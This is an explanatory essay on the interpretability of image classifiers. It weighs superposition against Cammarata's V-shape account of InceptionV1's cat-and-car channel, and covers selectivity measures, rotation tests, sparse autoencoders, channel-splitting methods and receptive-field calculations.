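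$$\text{terrier}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)\qquad \text{poodle}=\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)\qquad \text{car}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

| What is at the position | x | y | Terrier | Poodle | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Terrier and poodle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Terrier and car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Someone who studied only the first channel would find that it responds to both terriers and cars, and would call it polysemantic. The next layer can still distinguish the patterns as long as only one is present. It makes mistakes when two occur together, because a terrier beside a poodle produces the same activations as a car.

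How much these mistakes matter depends on how often the patterns occur. Suppose each pattern is present at half of all positions, independently of the others. Then 57% of the positions that contain any pattern contain more than one, and the layer will often be wrong. If each pattern is present at only 1% of positions, the figure falls to 1%. Patterns that are usually absent are called sparse. When patterns are sparse, the network gains a third detector and rarely makes these mistakes, so they add little to the average error that training reduces.

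The saving is larger in a layer with many channels. A layer with n channels has room for only n directions at right angles to one another but, as Olah and colleagues note, exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√n in size, which is 0.04 for 512 channels. A later channel that reads one direction therefore picks up about 4% of the strength of another active pattern. When m other patterns are active, these errors partly cancel and come to about √(m/n). With 512 channels, ten other active patterns give an error of about 14%, and 500 give an error about as large as the signal itself. The error depends on how many patterns are active at once and hardly at all on how many the network has stored.

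If networks pack several patterns into one channel, reading channels one at a time is a bad way to understand them. A network could group the same patterns in many almost equally good ways, so you would learn almost nothing from finding that cats and cars share a channel. Researchers would have to separate the patterns before studying them, which is the purpose of sparse autoencoders.

However, a mixed channel doesn't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways a network could end up with a mixed channel. In the simplest, the layer has enough channels for all its patterns, but the patterns' directions don't line up with the channels. For example, before a ReLU, a layer could represent one pattern as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the patterns don't interfere, but both channels respond to both patterns.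 To show that InceptionV1 stores its car pattern in superposition, researchers would also have to find a later channel that recovers the car pattern from the dog channels, as the third formula above does.

### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata was one of Olah's co-authors at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that poor architecture and weak tools made an orderly network look tangled.

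He says the cat-and-car channel detects a V shape. 雷峰网 reports that the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame, the tapering front of a car and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all raise the channel's value, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. The older visualisations were misleading because the optimisation could take shortcuts. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur got into the images even though the channel was responding to something else. Cammarata's team made the optimisation activate the channel in the same way real photographs do. They also looked at what the channel responds to least, in addition to what it responds to most.

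The V shape explains why looking for other sleek things would have failed, and the foxes and fireboats are the kind of evidence that the sleekness test required. Drawings would test the V shape more directly, as they did for the curve channel. Plain V shapes on a blank background should excite the channel, and the response should fall as the shapes become rounder. A V-shape explanation also has to account for the furry legs in the original description.

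*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) points out that the ReLU treats positive and negative values differently. Later layers receive only the positive ones, so they can't use this channel to tell a round shape, such as a ball, from a blank wall. But a round shape can still lower the channel's response to a V in the same window, which helps show what the channel computes.

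雷峰网 reports that Cammarata's team found a common pattern in the dog channels too. The team used automated research agents to trace gradients through the circuit and remove connections from it, and concluded that the channels respond to objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. Most of the visualisations showed dogs because ImageNet has far more dogs than cars. A car seen from the front activates the same channels, and later circuits for both cars and dogs use the channels' output.

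If the superposition account is right, a later channel must read the particular combination of dog channels to recover the car. Cammarata writes that no channel does. He adds that the car circuit was the only one of its kind that he ever saw or that he and Olah ever showed, and that he knows of no other published example. The missing channel seems to be his strongest argument about the original network, because superposition makes a definite prediction here and the prediction failed. But a claim of absence depends on how thoroughly the team searched, since a later channel could recover the car through many small weights rather than one large one.

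### Retraining the network

Cammarata blames the architecture for making the last layer so hard to read, saying it made the later layers overflow. He retrained InceptionV1 with what he calls ordinary improvements, keeping the model size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the channels in the new last layer are easily interpretable. He says designers had introduced these changes to help deep layers learn better, and that readability was an unintended benefit. 雷峰网 gives ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, as an example of a modern architecture whose last layer is more than 99% readable.

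Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. According to Cammarata, channels in the smallest networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one channel for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate channels for particular kinds. If a shortage of channels caused superposition, channels in the smallest networks should instead have mixed unrelated things more than those in larger networks did.

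A more extreme version of this experiment used mixed3b, the early layer that contains the curve detectors. 雷峰网 reports that Cammarata cut the layer's 480 channels to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual connection, so signals could not bypass it. All ten channels were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered round shapes.

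But this is a weak test of superposition, because curves are common. *Curve Detectors* reports that each curve channel is active at about 10% of positions. In the three-pattern example, patterns that common would collide at about 10% of the positions that contain anything, and representing hundreds of them with ten channels would cause far more collisions. With patterns this common, you would expect broad categories even if superposition is real. The 300-fold range is a better test because it includes the later layers, where a pattern such as a car appears in few photographs.

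*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) gives some evidence that not every channel detects a single pattern. It used sparse autoencoders to split some of the polysemantic channels in the network's early layers into parts that were easier to interpret, and found curve detectors at angles missing from the individual channels. But a channel that covers a broad category could also be split this way, so the result doesn't show that the original mixtures were arbitrary.

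The figure of 99–100% also depends on what "easily interpretable" means. Colin and colleagues found that people's confidence is a poor guide to interpretability, and in Zimmermann and colleagues' human tests, newer networks did no better than InceptionV1. Those tests don't contradict Cammarata's result, because they sampled units throughout each network and used different visualisations. It would help to give people the same prediction task on the last layers of his retrained network and the original.

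### How a channel might grow

Cammarata doesn't claim that every channel has one meaning. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a channel first learns one pattern during training and then extends to related patterns. 雷峰网 gives the example of a channel that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers. It might then extend to other yellow things, round objects, dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary.

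If channels grow by generalising, as this account holds, each new pattern a channel detects should resemble one it already detected. Under superposition, the network packs patterns together merely because they don't interfere, so those that share a channel need not be related. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, the deep layers were still messy, but the least readable channels he could find were expanding to cover what he considered reasonable neighbouring patterns.

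People are good at finding connections, and with four or five steps they could probably get from rapeseed to almost anything. Watching a channel during training is more convincing than making up a chain afterwards, because the steps have to appear in the right order. Researchers could also add a control by making random mixtures of channels, following them through training in the same way, and asking people who don't know which is which to explain both the channels and the mixtures. The control matters because the random mixtures that Zhou and colleagues made could also look consistent.

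### The replies

The essay makes a larger claim about language models, and much of the criticism concerns that claim or the prospects of the whole field. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary.

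*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), a news article based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three sceptical replies to the post. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models, and objected that the post misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture of interpretability much. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier.

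Even if Hilton's objection is entirely right, InceptionV1 could still be readable, since a 2014 image classifier is tiny compared with the leading models. Nanda's reply also concerns the importance of the result, and is compatible with the network having a V-shape detector. Potts's objection applies more directly to the image work. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis, and what counts as "reasonable neighbouring territory" is a matter of judgement. But he retrained the network, and other researchers can repeat that experiment, so "hunch" is too weak a word for this part of the essay. According to the same article, Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

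Two studies of language models in November 2026 supported part of his case. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in one Qwen model had a single role or one dominant role. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons a model needs for each piece of text to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. None of the three studies tested convolutional channels.

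### When do several things count as one?

Much of the disagreement about the cat-and-car channel is about what counts as one pattern. Olah and colleagues call any channel that responds to several different cases "multifaceted", and reserve "polysemantic" for those whose cases are unrelated. Their dog-head channel responds to heads facing left and heads facing right, which look quite different in pixels, but they count it as a detector of one thing. The cat-and-car channel seemed different because nobody knew what connected its cases. If the V shape is right, the channel's classification changed in 2026 from polysemantic to a detector of one thing, although its weights stayed the same.

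A description that covers both cats and cars must also rule things out, because a vague enough description can connect anything. A V-shape detector should respond to V shapes that are neither cats nor cars, and should ignore a sleeping cat if no part of it forms a V. Researchers can also look at which earlier channels drive the response and how later channels use it. Tigges and colleagues do this for language models because they think whether a neuron seems to have one meaning can depend on how people choose to divide up concepts. Cammarata thinks the exact number of patterns matters much less than why they share a neuron.

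Weak activations complicate the count further. Cammarata notes that including them tends to add related things, and gives the example of a language-model neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A curve channel's response also fades gradually, so there is no obvious point to stop counting. Lowering the threshold widens what the channel detects from clear curves at one angle to a range of angles and imperfect curves.

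There are also different ways to set the threshold. Taking the top 1% of each channel's values keeps about a tenth of a curve channel's positive values. For a channel that is active at only 0.1% of positions, the same rule keeps every positive value, however weak, plus nine zeros for each one. A researcher could instead keep everything above half of the channel's highest value, but then one unusual photograph can move the threshold. Cammarata is wary of applying one standard to all neurons and thinks researchers should pay more attention to each neuron's own range of activations. This is sensible for studying a single neuron, but it makes a figure such as 90% or 99% hard to compare with other researchers' figures.

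### Measuring selectivity

Researchers were arguing about such figures well before Cammarata's essay. In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that some researchers took meaningful neurons almost for granted, while others thought the reported examples were mistakes. They disagreed partly because different measures of selectivity, meaning how strongly a channel prefers one category, can give very different results for the same channel.

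Suppose we run a network on 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show cars. One channel outputs 10 for 20 of the car photographs and 0 for the other 80. Of the 900 photographs without cars, it outputs 1 for 180 and 0 for the rest.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of cars among the 20 strongest responses | 100% |
| Share of cars among all positive responses | 10% |
| Share of the total activation that comes from cars | 53% |
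| Share of all cars that activate the channel | 20% |
| Selectivity from average activations | 0.82 |

The last measure compares the average activation for the preferred category, μ₁, with the average for everything else, μ₂:

$$\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\mu_1+\mu_2}=\frac{2-0.2}{2+0.2}\approx 0.82$$

The selectivity score ranges from 0 for no preference to 1 for a channel that responds only to its preferred category. A channel that scores 0.82 for cars can still be a poor car detector. Here, the channel misses four out of five cars, and nine tenths of the photographs that activate it contain no car, even though the photographs that activate it most strongly would all show cars.

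Gale, Martin and colleagues compared measures of this kind in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained to identify objects or scenes?* (2020). They found that both the share of the preferred category among the strongest responses and the measure based on averages made AlexNet's units look more selective than they were. Even the most selective units missed many examples of their object, responded to many other things, or did both. They found similar problems in units of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that other researchers had called object detectors, and concluded that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

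That conclusion is a useful warning against trusting the top images, but it goes too far if it means that the channels detect nothing in particular. A channel that found every wheel and ignored everything else would respond to cars, bicycles, tractors and prams, so it would have a high rate of false alarms as a detector of any one of them. The cat-and-car channel fails as a detector of either cats or cars for the same reason, whether or not Cammarata is right about it. To measure how well it detects V shapes, someone would first have to label photographs for them.

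## Would combinations of channels be better units than channels?

When we ask whether a channel detects cats or V shapes, we assume that channels are the right units to study. The alternative is a direction, a fixed weighted combination of a layer's channels. To get a direction's value at a position, you multiply each entry of the position vector by the weight for that channel and add the results. A channel is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so a layer with 512 channels has 512 such directions and infinitely many others.

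### Why the channel axes might be special

Convolution alone gives no reason to prefer channels over combinations of them. If a layer had no ReLU, we could replace its channels with a rotated set, in which each new channel combines all the old ones, and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. The network would give the same output for every image.

The ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each channel separately. Suppose two channels have the values x = 1 and y = −1. The ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new channels are (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2, with values 1.41 and 0. The ReLU doesn't change these, so undoing the rotation gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and the network computes something different. Reordering the channels, or multiplying each by a positive number, can be undone after the ReLU without changing the result.

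Training may favor giving a pattern its own channel, because the ReLU can then discard weak evidence for that pattern without affecting the others. But the next layer can still read any combination of channels, so we can only find out by experiment how closely patterns line up with individual channels.

### Random directions and the rotation test

An early experiment suggested that the features a network detects don't align with individual units at all. In 2013, researchers compared the units in a network's last feature layer with random directions in that layer, which are weighted combinations of its units. For each unit and direction, they looked at the images that gave it the highest value. The images for random directions had as much in common as the images for single units.

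Bau and colleagues treated this result as the default assumption and tested it with Network Dissection. They took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and multiplied every position vector by a random rotation matrix Q. Each of the 256 new channels mixes all the old ones, typically with weights of about 1/16 in size. If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, then

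$$g(f(x))=g\big(Q^{\mathsf T}\,(Q f(x))\big)$$

so a network that receives the rotated values can undo the rotation and classify exactly as well as before. If random directions were as meaningful as channels, the number of concepts with a detector should have stayed about the same. It fell by 80%.

They also rotated the axes part of the way, using fractional powers Q^α with α between 0 and 1. (In two dimensions, if Q turns the axes by 60 degrees, Q^0.5 turns them by 30.) The further the axes turned, the fewer concepts had a detector. Zhou and colleagues found a significant drop in the number of concepts with a detector in a second network too. For most concepts, the best single channel matched the concept better than the best direction in the rotated layer did.

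Both results can be right because the experiments measured different things. The 2013 comparison used only the images at the top of each ranking. Related channels, such as a layer's many dog channels, tend to be active together, so a random combination can reach its highest values on images with a common subject and still respond to many other things further down the ranking. Zhou and colleagues' random combinations that seemed to detect heads behaved this way. Network Dissection is a harder test because it covers the whole dataset. The experiments also used different networks and layers.

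The rotation test is the better evidence that channels are special, at least in AlexNet. But it only compares channels with random directions, and a carefully chosen direction might do better than any channel.

### How many channels does a concept need?

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, chose directions with the help of labels. They used the same concepts as Network Dissection and the same threshold T_k for each channel. For each concept, they trained one weight per channel to mark the concept's pixels. A position counts as part of the concept if the weights of all the channels above their thresholds add up to more than zero:

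$$\sum_k w_k\,\big[A[i,j,k]>T_k\big]>0$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Fong and Vedaldi compared the result with the best single channel on images they had not used for training. In a second task, they used the average of each channel map to predict only whether the concept was somewhere in the image.

On average, combinations did better than single channels at both tasks, mainly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The advantage began in the first layer, and for some colours the combination scored up to four times as high. To find out how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights and trained again. In the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, marking pixels worked best with 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Adding more channels made the results worse for parts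 and materials. For the second task, results stopped improving at around 50 channels for most types of concept, and at around 15 for scenes.

This is strong evidence that most concepts don't have their own channel, but it doesn't show whether each channel detects one pattern. If a layer had one perfect detector for dog heads facing left and another for dog heads facing right, marking all dog heads would take both. A combination can also use patterns that merely occur together. A channel for roads would help to find cars, so training would probably give that channel some weight in a combination for cars, even if no later layer combined roads and cars in that way.

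### Finding directions without labels

A person has to supply the concepts for Net2Vec, so it can't find a pattern that nobody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the activations alone. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form. An encoder turns a vector x of d activations into a longer list z of n feature values, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

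$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{e}\,x+b_{e})\qquad\qquad \hat x=W_{d}\,z+b_{d}$$

Each column of W_d is a direction, and the matching entry of z gives its strength. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^{2}+\lambda\sum_m |z_m|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

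The two-channel layer that represents a terrier by (1, 0), a poodle by (0, 1) and a car by (1, 1) shows the penalty's effect. Suppose the autoencoder can use three directions of length 1: the terrier's, the poodle's and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild the car's vector exactly from the first two, with feature values of 1 and 1, or from the diagonal alone, with a value of 1.41. The penalty is 2λ in the first case and 1.41λ in the second, so training favours a separate car feature, although no channel detects only cars. But the autoencoder can't recover information that the layer has lost, so it still represents a terrier beside a poodle as a car.

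Training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the feature values smaller. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* prevents this by multiplying each value by the length of its direction.

In a convolutional network, the vector x is a position vector. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, took the last 7×7×768 tensor of a ConvNeXt that recognises 70 families of aircraft, treated it as 49 separate vectors per photograph, and applied one autoencoder with 8,192 features to all of them. Because the encoder uses the same weights at every position, it is in effect a 1×1 convolution with 8,192 output channels. Its output is a 7×7×8,192 tensor in which each feature has its own map, as each channel does. The autoencoder thus replaces the channels with a new set of patterns but keeps the same grid of positions, so if the channel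 maps are misleading about where something is, the feature maps will be too.

Some of the aircraft features had clear themes, such as landing gear, fuselage windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. None of the eight that Sharma studied closely matched a single concept exactly. For example, the landing-gear feature also responded to engines, and its 50 strongest patches all came from Boeing 737s.

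### The missing curve detectors

InceptionV1's curve channels are a better test case, because drawings had already shown what they respond to. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* trained one autoencoder for each of the first five layers. The one for the curve channels' layer covered part of that layer and had eight times as many features as that part had channels. Some of its features closely matched known curve channels, and others responded to curves at angles between those the channels detect.

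Olah and colleagues could not classify one mixed channel in an earlier layer, which turned out to contribute to features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and more complex edge patterns. Another channel, which responded most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

The clearest case was a "double curve" channel, which responds to curves at two very different angles. It split mainly into three features: one for each curve, and a third that still responded to both. When the autoencoder was trained with a larger λ, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. The double-curve feature may have been a mistake that the stronger penalty corrected, but if a researcher raises λ until a mixture disappears, the result partly reflects that choice.

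A similar doubt applies to the new curve detectors. If two channels prefer neighbouring angles and respond to overlapping ranges, their sum can respond most strongly to the angle between them, whether or not the network uses that sum. Finding a later channel that uses the new direction would show that the network does. The paper is, by its own description, a very early report based on examples. Its autoencoder also covered only one of the layer's parallel branches. In a later experiment on the whole layer, even the features most concentrated in that branch had only about 80% of their weight there.

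### Splitting channels inside the network

An autoencoder is separate from the network and approximates it. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) instead rebuilt part of the network itself, splitting a mixed channel into several cleaner ones without changing the output. In their example, channel 1660 near the end of a ResNet-50 supports both "digital clock" and "cauliflower".

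One test for polysemantic channels starts with channels that matter to two classes, which are those that supply more than 3% of the layer's attribution for at least 75% of each class's training images. For each class, the test lists how much every channel in the previous layer contributes to the chosen channel. If the two lists are similar, the channel probably detects something the classes share, such as fur in two breeds of dog. If the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the lists) is below 0.5, as it was for clocks and cauliflowers (0.47), the test counts the channel as polysemantic.

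Hesse and colleagues split a channel by sorting its incoming weights. Suppose a channel has a weight of 2 from an input that mainly serves clocks, 3 from one that mainly serves cauliflowers, and 1 from one that serves both. On a photograph of a clock, the three inputs are 4, 0 and 2, so the channel's value is 8 + 0 + 2 = 10. The split replaces this channel with three. The clock channel drops the cauliflower weight and gives 8 + 2 = 10, and the cauliflower channel drops the clock weight and gives 0 + 2 = 2. Both include the shared input, so the network subtracts a third channel that contains only that input and has a value of 2. The total is 10 + 2 − 2 = 10, the same as the original channel's value.

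On photographs not used to make the split, each new channel in this layer had on average 114% or 125% of the original channel's activation for its own class, and a slightly negative value for the other class. Feature visualisations also became clearer, although faint cauliflower patterns remained in the image for the clock channel. This separation of the classes is to be expected, because the method sorts the weights by class. The method also needs class labels, handles two concepts at a time, and uses hand-picked thresholds.

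*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for labels. The method collects the positions where a channel is most active and computes how much each input contributed there, which is the input's value times its weight. It then groups positions with similar contributions, and the grouping algorithm determines the number of groups. Each group gets its own subunit. An input's whole weight goes to one subunit if the input matters clearly more to that group, and is split equally if the input is shared. In the clock example, the subunits would have values of 8 + 1 = 9 and 0 + 1 = 1. These add up to 10, so no third channel is needed.

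Most of the experiments used DINOv2, a vision transformer. DUNE kept its accuracy of 84.3%, and the average similarity between a unit's strongest images rose from 36.2 to 64.9, higher than for any sparse autoencoder in the comparison. Dividing the weights at random gave only 35.7, so having more units doesn't explain the gain. The results for the one convolutional network, a ConvNeXtV2, were less clear. The table compares DUNE with the two sparse autoencoders that did best there:

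| | Original channels | DUNE | Matching Pursuit autoencoder | BatchTopK autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.74% | 86.74% | 86.69% | 86.70% |
| Variance of activations reproduced | 100% | 100% | 84.0% | 84.8% |
| Similarity of strongest images | 9.9 | 32.7 | 30.4 | 25.7 |
| Activation predictable from one concept | 18.2 | 18.5 | 33.0 | 29.8 |
| Rank for coherence, out of six methods | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

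The first measure of interpretability uses only the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly. The second is how well the presence of one named concept predicts the unit's activation on new images, including weak activations. DUNE hardly improved on the original channels by this second measure. For the ranking, three vision-language models judged which unit's top nine images had more in common. The second measure deserves the most weight because descriptions that fit a unit's top images often don't fit images that activate it less strongly. On this network, the autoencoders do much better by that measure.

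The original channels came last in the ranking. This is consistent with 雷峰网's report that more than 99% of the channels in a ConvNeXt's last layer are readable, because a ranking shows only which units are more coherent than others. It suggests that even a layer with readable channels can contain directions that are more readable.

DUNE also leaves two problems unsolved. It splits each channel separately, so a pattern spread over ten channels stays spread over those ten. It can also split a channel that people would count as having one meaning. A program that groups activations by their inputs might well divide InceptionV1's dog-head channel into left-facing and right-facing heads. If Cammarata is right that the cat-and-car channel detects a V shape, the program could split that channel too, because the V's edges come from fur in one photograph and metal in another.

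### Do the new directions belong to the network?

Unlike the splitting methods, a sparse autoencoder does not capture everything in the activations. On ConvNeXtV2, the two autoencoders in the table missed about 15% of the variance but lowered accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, so most of what they missed had little to do with naming ImageNet categories. On DINOv2, the least accurate autoencoder lowered accuracy more, from 84.3% to 77.6%.

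Even a near-perfect reconstruction is informative only if few features are active at a time and they respond to something recognisable. Sharma's autoencoder reproduced 99.8% of the variance, but with 8,192 features for 768 channels, an autoencoder could do this without finding anything new. Any number equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so 1,536 features would be enough to copy every vector exactly, by splitting each channel into one feature for its positive values and one for its negative values.

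Recognisable features can come from the method rather than the network. Hesse and colleagues cite a finding that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Bağcı and colleagues trained each kind of autoencoder three times on the same DINOv2 activations, changing only the random starting weights, and matched up the resulting directions. The average similarity ranged from 13% to 87% depending on the kind of autoencoder, compared with 92% for repeated runs of DUNE. If a direction appears in one run and not the next, it is hard to argue that the direction is one of the network's own units. Cirillo and colleagues also point out that nothing guarantees that a concept you want to study will be among the learned features.

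The number of features is also partly a matter of choice. Curves can have any angle, so a larger dictionary could divide the same range of angles more finely, and there may be no definite number of curve detectors in InceptionV1. Human tests could check whether the finer features are easier to predict, but Colin and colleagues ran their human tests of such features only on transformers.

Sharma tested whether the aircraft classifier depends on individual features. For each of the eight, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated it most and set the feature to zero at all 49 positions. The score for the correct aircraft fell by only 0.1 on average, and the predicted family never changed. Blurring a 3×3 block around the same patch lowered the score by 4.5 and changed 22% of the predictions, while blurring a random block changed 4.5% of them. The features therefore responded to parts of the photograph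 that mattered, but none was essential on its own. The classifier may use several features for the same part of an aircraft, in which case removing one at a time would underestimate their combined effect.

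## Does a position deep in the network still report on the same place in the image?

Maps of channels and directions both assume the position hypothesis, which is that the numbers at a position depend mainly on the pixels beneath it. This holds by design in the first layer, where a neuron with a 3×3 kernel depends on only nine pixels. In the last layer, a neuron can often depend on the whole image, and only experiments can show how much of the image affects it.

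### Which pixels can reach a neuron

Three numbers describe the grid of positions after layer l. S_l is the spacing between neighbouring positions, measured in pixels of the original image. R_l is the width of each receptive field, and c_l is the pixel at the centre of the first position's field, counting from zero. For a layer with kernel width k_l, stride s_l and padding p_l,

$$R_l=R_{l-1}+(k_l-1)\,S_{l-1}\qquad c_l=c_{l-1}+\Big(\frac{k_l-1}{2}-p_l\Big)S_{l-1}\qquad S_l=s_l\,S_{l-1}$$

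The calculation starts from the image itself, with R₀ = S₀ = 1 and c₀ = 0. A kernel of width k_l covers k_l neighbouring positions of the previous layer, and the outermost two are (k_l − 1)S_{l−1} pixels apart, so the field widens by that amount. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also give the width after L layers in a single formula:

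$$R_L=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

Here is the calculation for a small stack of five layers:

| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Padding | Field width | First centre | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Max pooling | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Convolution | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 4 |

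Position 3 of the last layer is centred at 0.5 + 3×4 = 12.5, and its field covers columns 3 to 22. The next position covers columns 7 to 26, so the two share 16 of their 20 columns. The first and last convolutions have kernels of the same size, but the first adds only 2 pixels to the field and the last adds 8, because the strides in between have spread the positions out.

In real classifiers, the final fields can be nearly as wide as the input image, or wider. Araujo and colleagues list widths of 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for one version of Inception, with neighboring fields spaced 32 pixels apart in all four. A common input size is 224×224 pixels. At that size, by their figures, the central position in VGG-16 can depend on about 90% of the image, and a corner position on about 30%. In ResNet-50, even a corner position can depend on every pixel.

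Many networks also have parallel paths that split and rejoin. A position then has a single centre only if every path has the same spacing and centres. Araujo and colleagues describe a toy network that pads only one of its two paths, so the paths combine evidence from different places in the image.

### Which pixels matter most

A pixel at the edge of the field can reach the neuron by only one route through the layers, while a pixel in the middle can reach it by many. For a row of pixels and kernels of width 3, the number of routes from each pixel is

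```
one layer              1  1  1
two layers          1  2  3  2  1
three layers     1  3  6  7  6  3  1
```

After ten layers the field is 21 pixels wide. The middle pixel has 8,953 of the 59,049 routes, and each end pixel still has one.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the neuron's value, meaning how fast the value changes as the pixel changes. The effective receptive field is the region where this influence is appreciable. If all the weights are equal and there is no ReLU, the influence is proportional to the number of routes, which approaches a bell-shaped Gaussian curve as layers are added. For n layers with kernels of width k and a stride of 1, its standard deviation is

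$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^{2}-1)}{12}}$$

With 3×3 kernels, ten layers give a field 21 pixels wide with a standard deviation of 2.6 pixels. Forty layers give a field 81 pixels wide with a standard deviation of 5.2 pixels. The field becomes about four times as wide, but its effective part only doubles in width. The pixels within two standard deviations of the centre cover about half of the field's width after ten layers and a quarter after forty.

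Trained weights are not all equal. For random weights without a ReLU, Luo and colleagues proved that the typical size of the derivative follows the same bell shape. In simulations, including some with ReLUs, the effective size grew roughly as the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the 0.5 that the formula predicts. *Capacity allocation through neural network layers* (2019) derives the same shape and square-root growth another way, with influence diffusing outwards from layer to layer.

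Training widens the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet, whose top layer had a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels, to label the parts of street scenes. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards. A circle 150 pixels across still covers only about 7% of the theoretical field.

These derivatives describe tiny changes to pixels, and removing a whole object is a much larger change. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, tested larger changes by covering parts of photographs. For each channel, they took the photographs that activated it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, with a small 11×11 patch of random pixels in a different place each time. They recorded how much each patch changed the activation, centred the resulting map on the position with the highest activation, and averaged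 the maps. The table gives the average field widths in pixels for an AlexNet trained on scenes:

| | Pooling 1 | Pooling 2 | Convolution 3 | Convolution 4 | Last pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 19 | 67 | 99 | 131 | 195 |
| Measured | 17.8 | 37.4 | 52.1 | 60.0 | 72.0 |

The measured field in the last layer covers about 14% of the theoretical area. This is good evidence for the position hypothesis, because influence from scattered places would have spread over the whole field once the maps were centred and averaged. But an average can hide exceptions, and the photographs were all ones that activated each channel strongly. The measured field is also 72 pixels wide, about a third of the photograph's width, so a single bright cell on a 32-pixel grid suggests a more precise location than the evidence supports.

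### Finding objects without box labels

If positions deep in the network still match the same places in the image, a heatmap should land on the object even when the network was trained without object locations. Zhou and colleagues tested this directly with class activation mapping, which makes a heatmap by weighting the last layer's channels by their importance to a class. They used a GoogLeNet trained only on category labels, with its last layers modified to give a 14×14 grid. They kept every position above 20% of the heatmap's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area.

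Under ImageNet's rules, the network gets five guesses, and at least one must have both the right category and a box that overlaps the true one sufficiently. The modified GoogLeNet failed on 42.9% of test photographs, or 37.1% with a more elaborate way of choosing boxes. An AlexNet trained with boxes failed on 34.2%, and a GoogLeNet trained with boxes on 26.7%. Some of these failures were failures to classify objects rather than to locate them, since none of the modified network's five guesses had the right category in about 13% of validation photographs.

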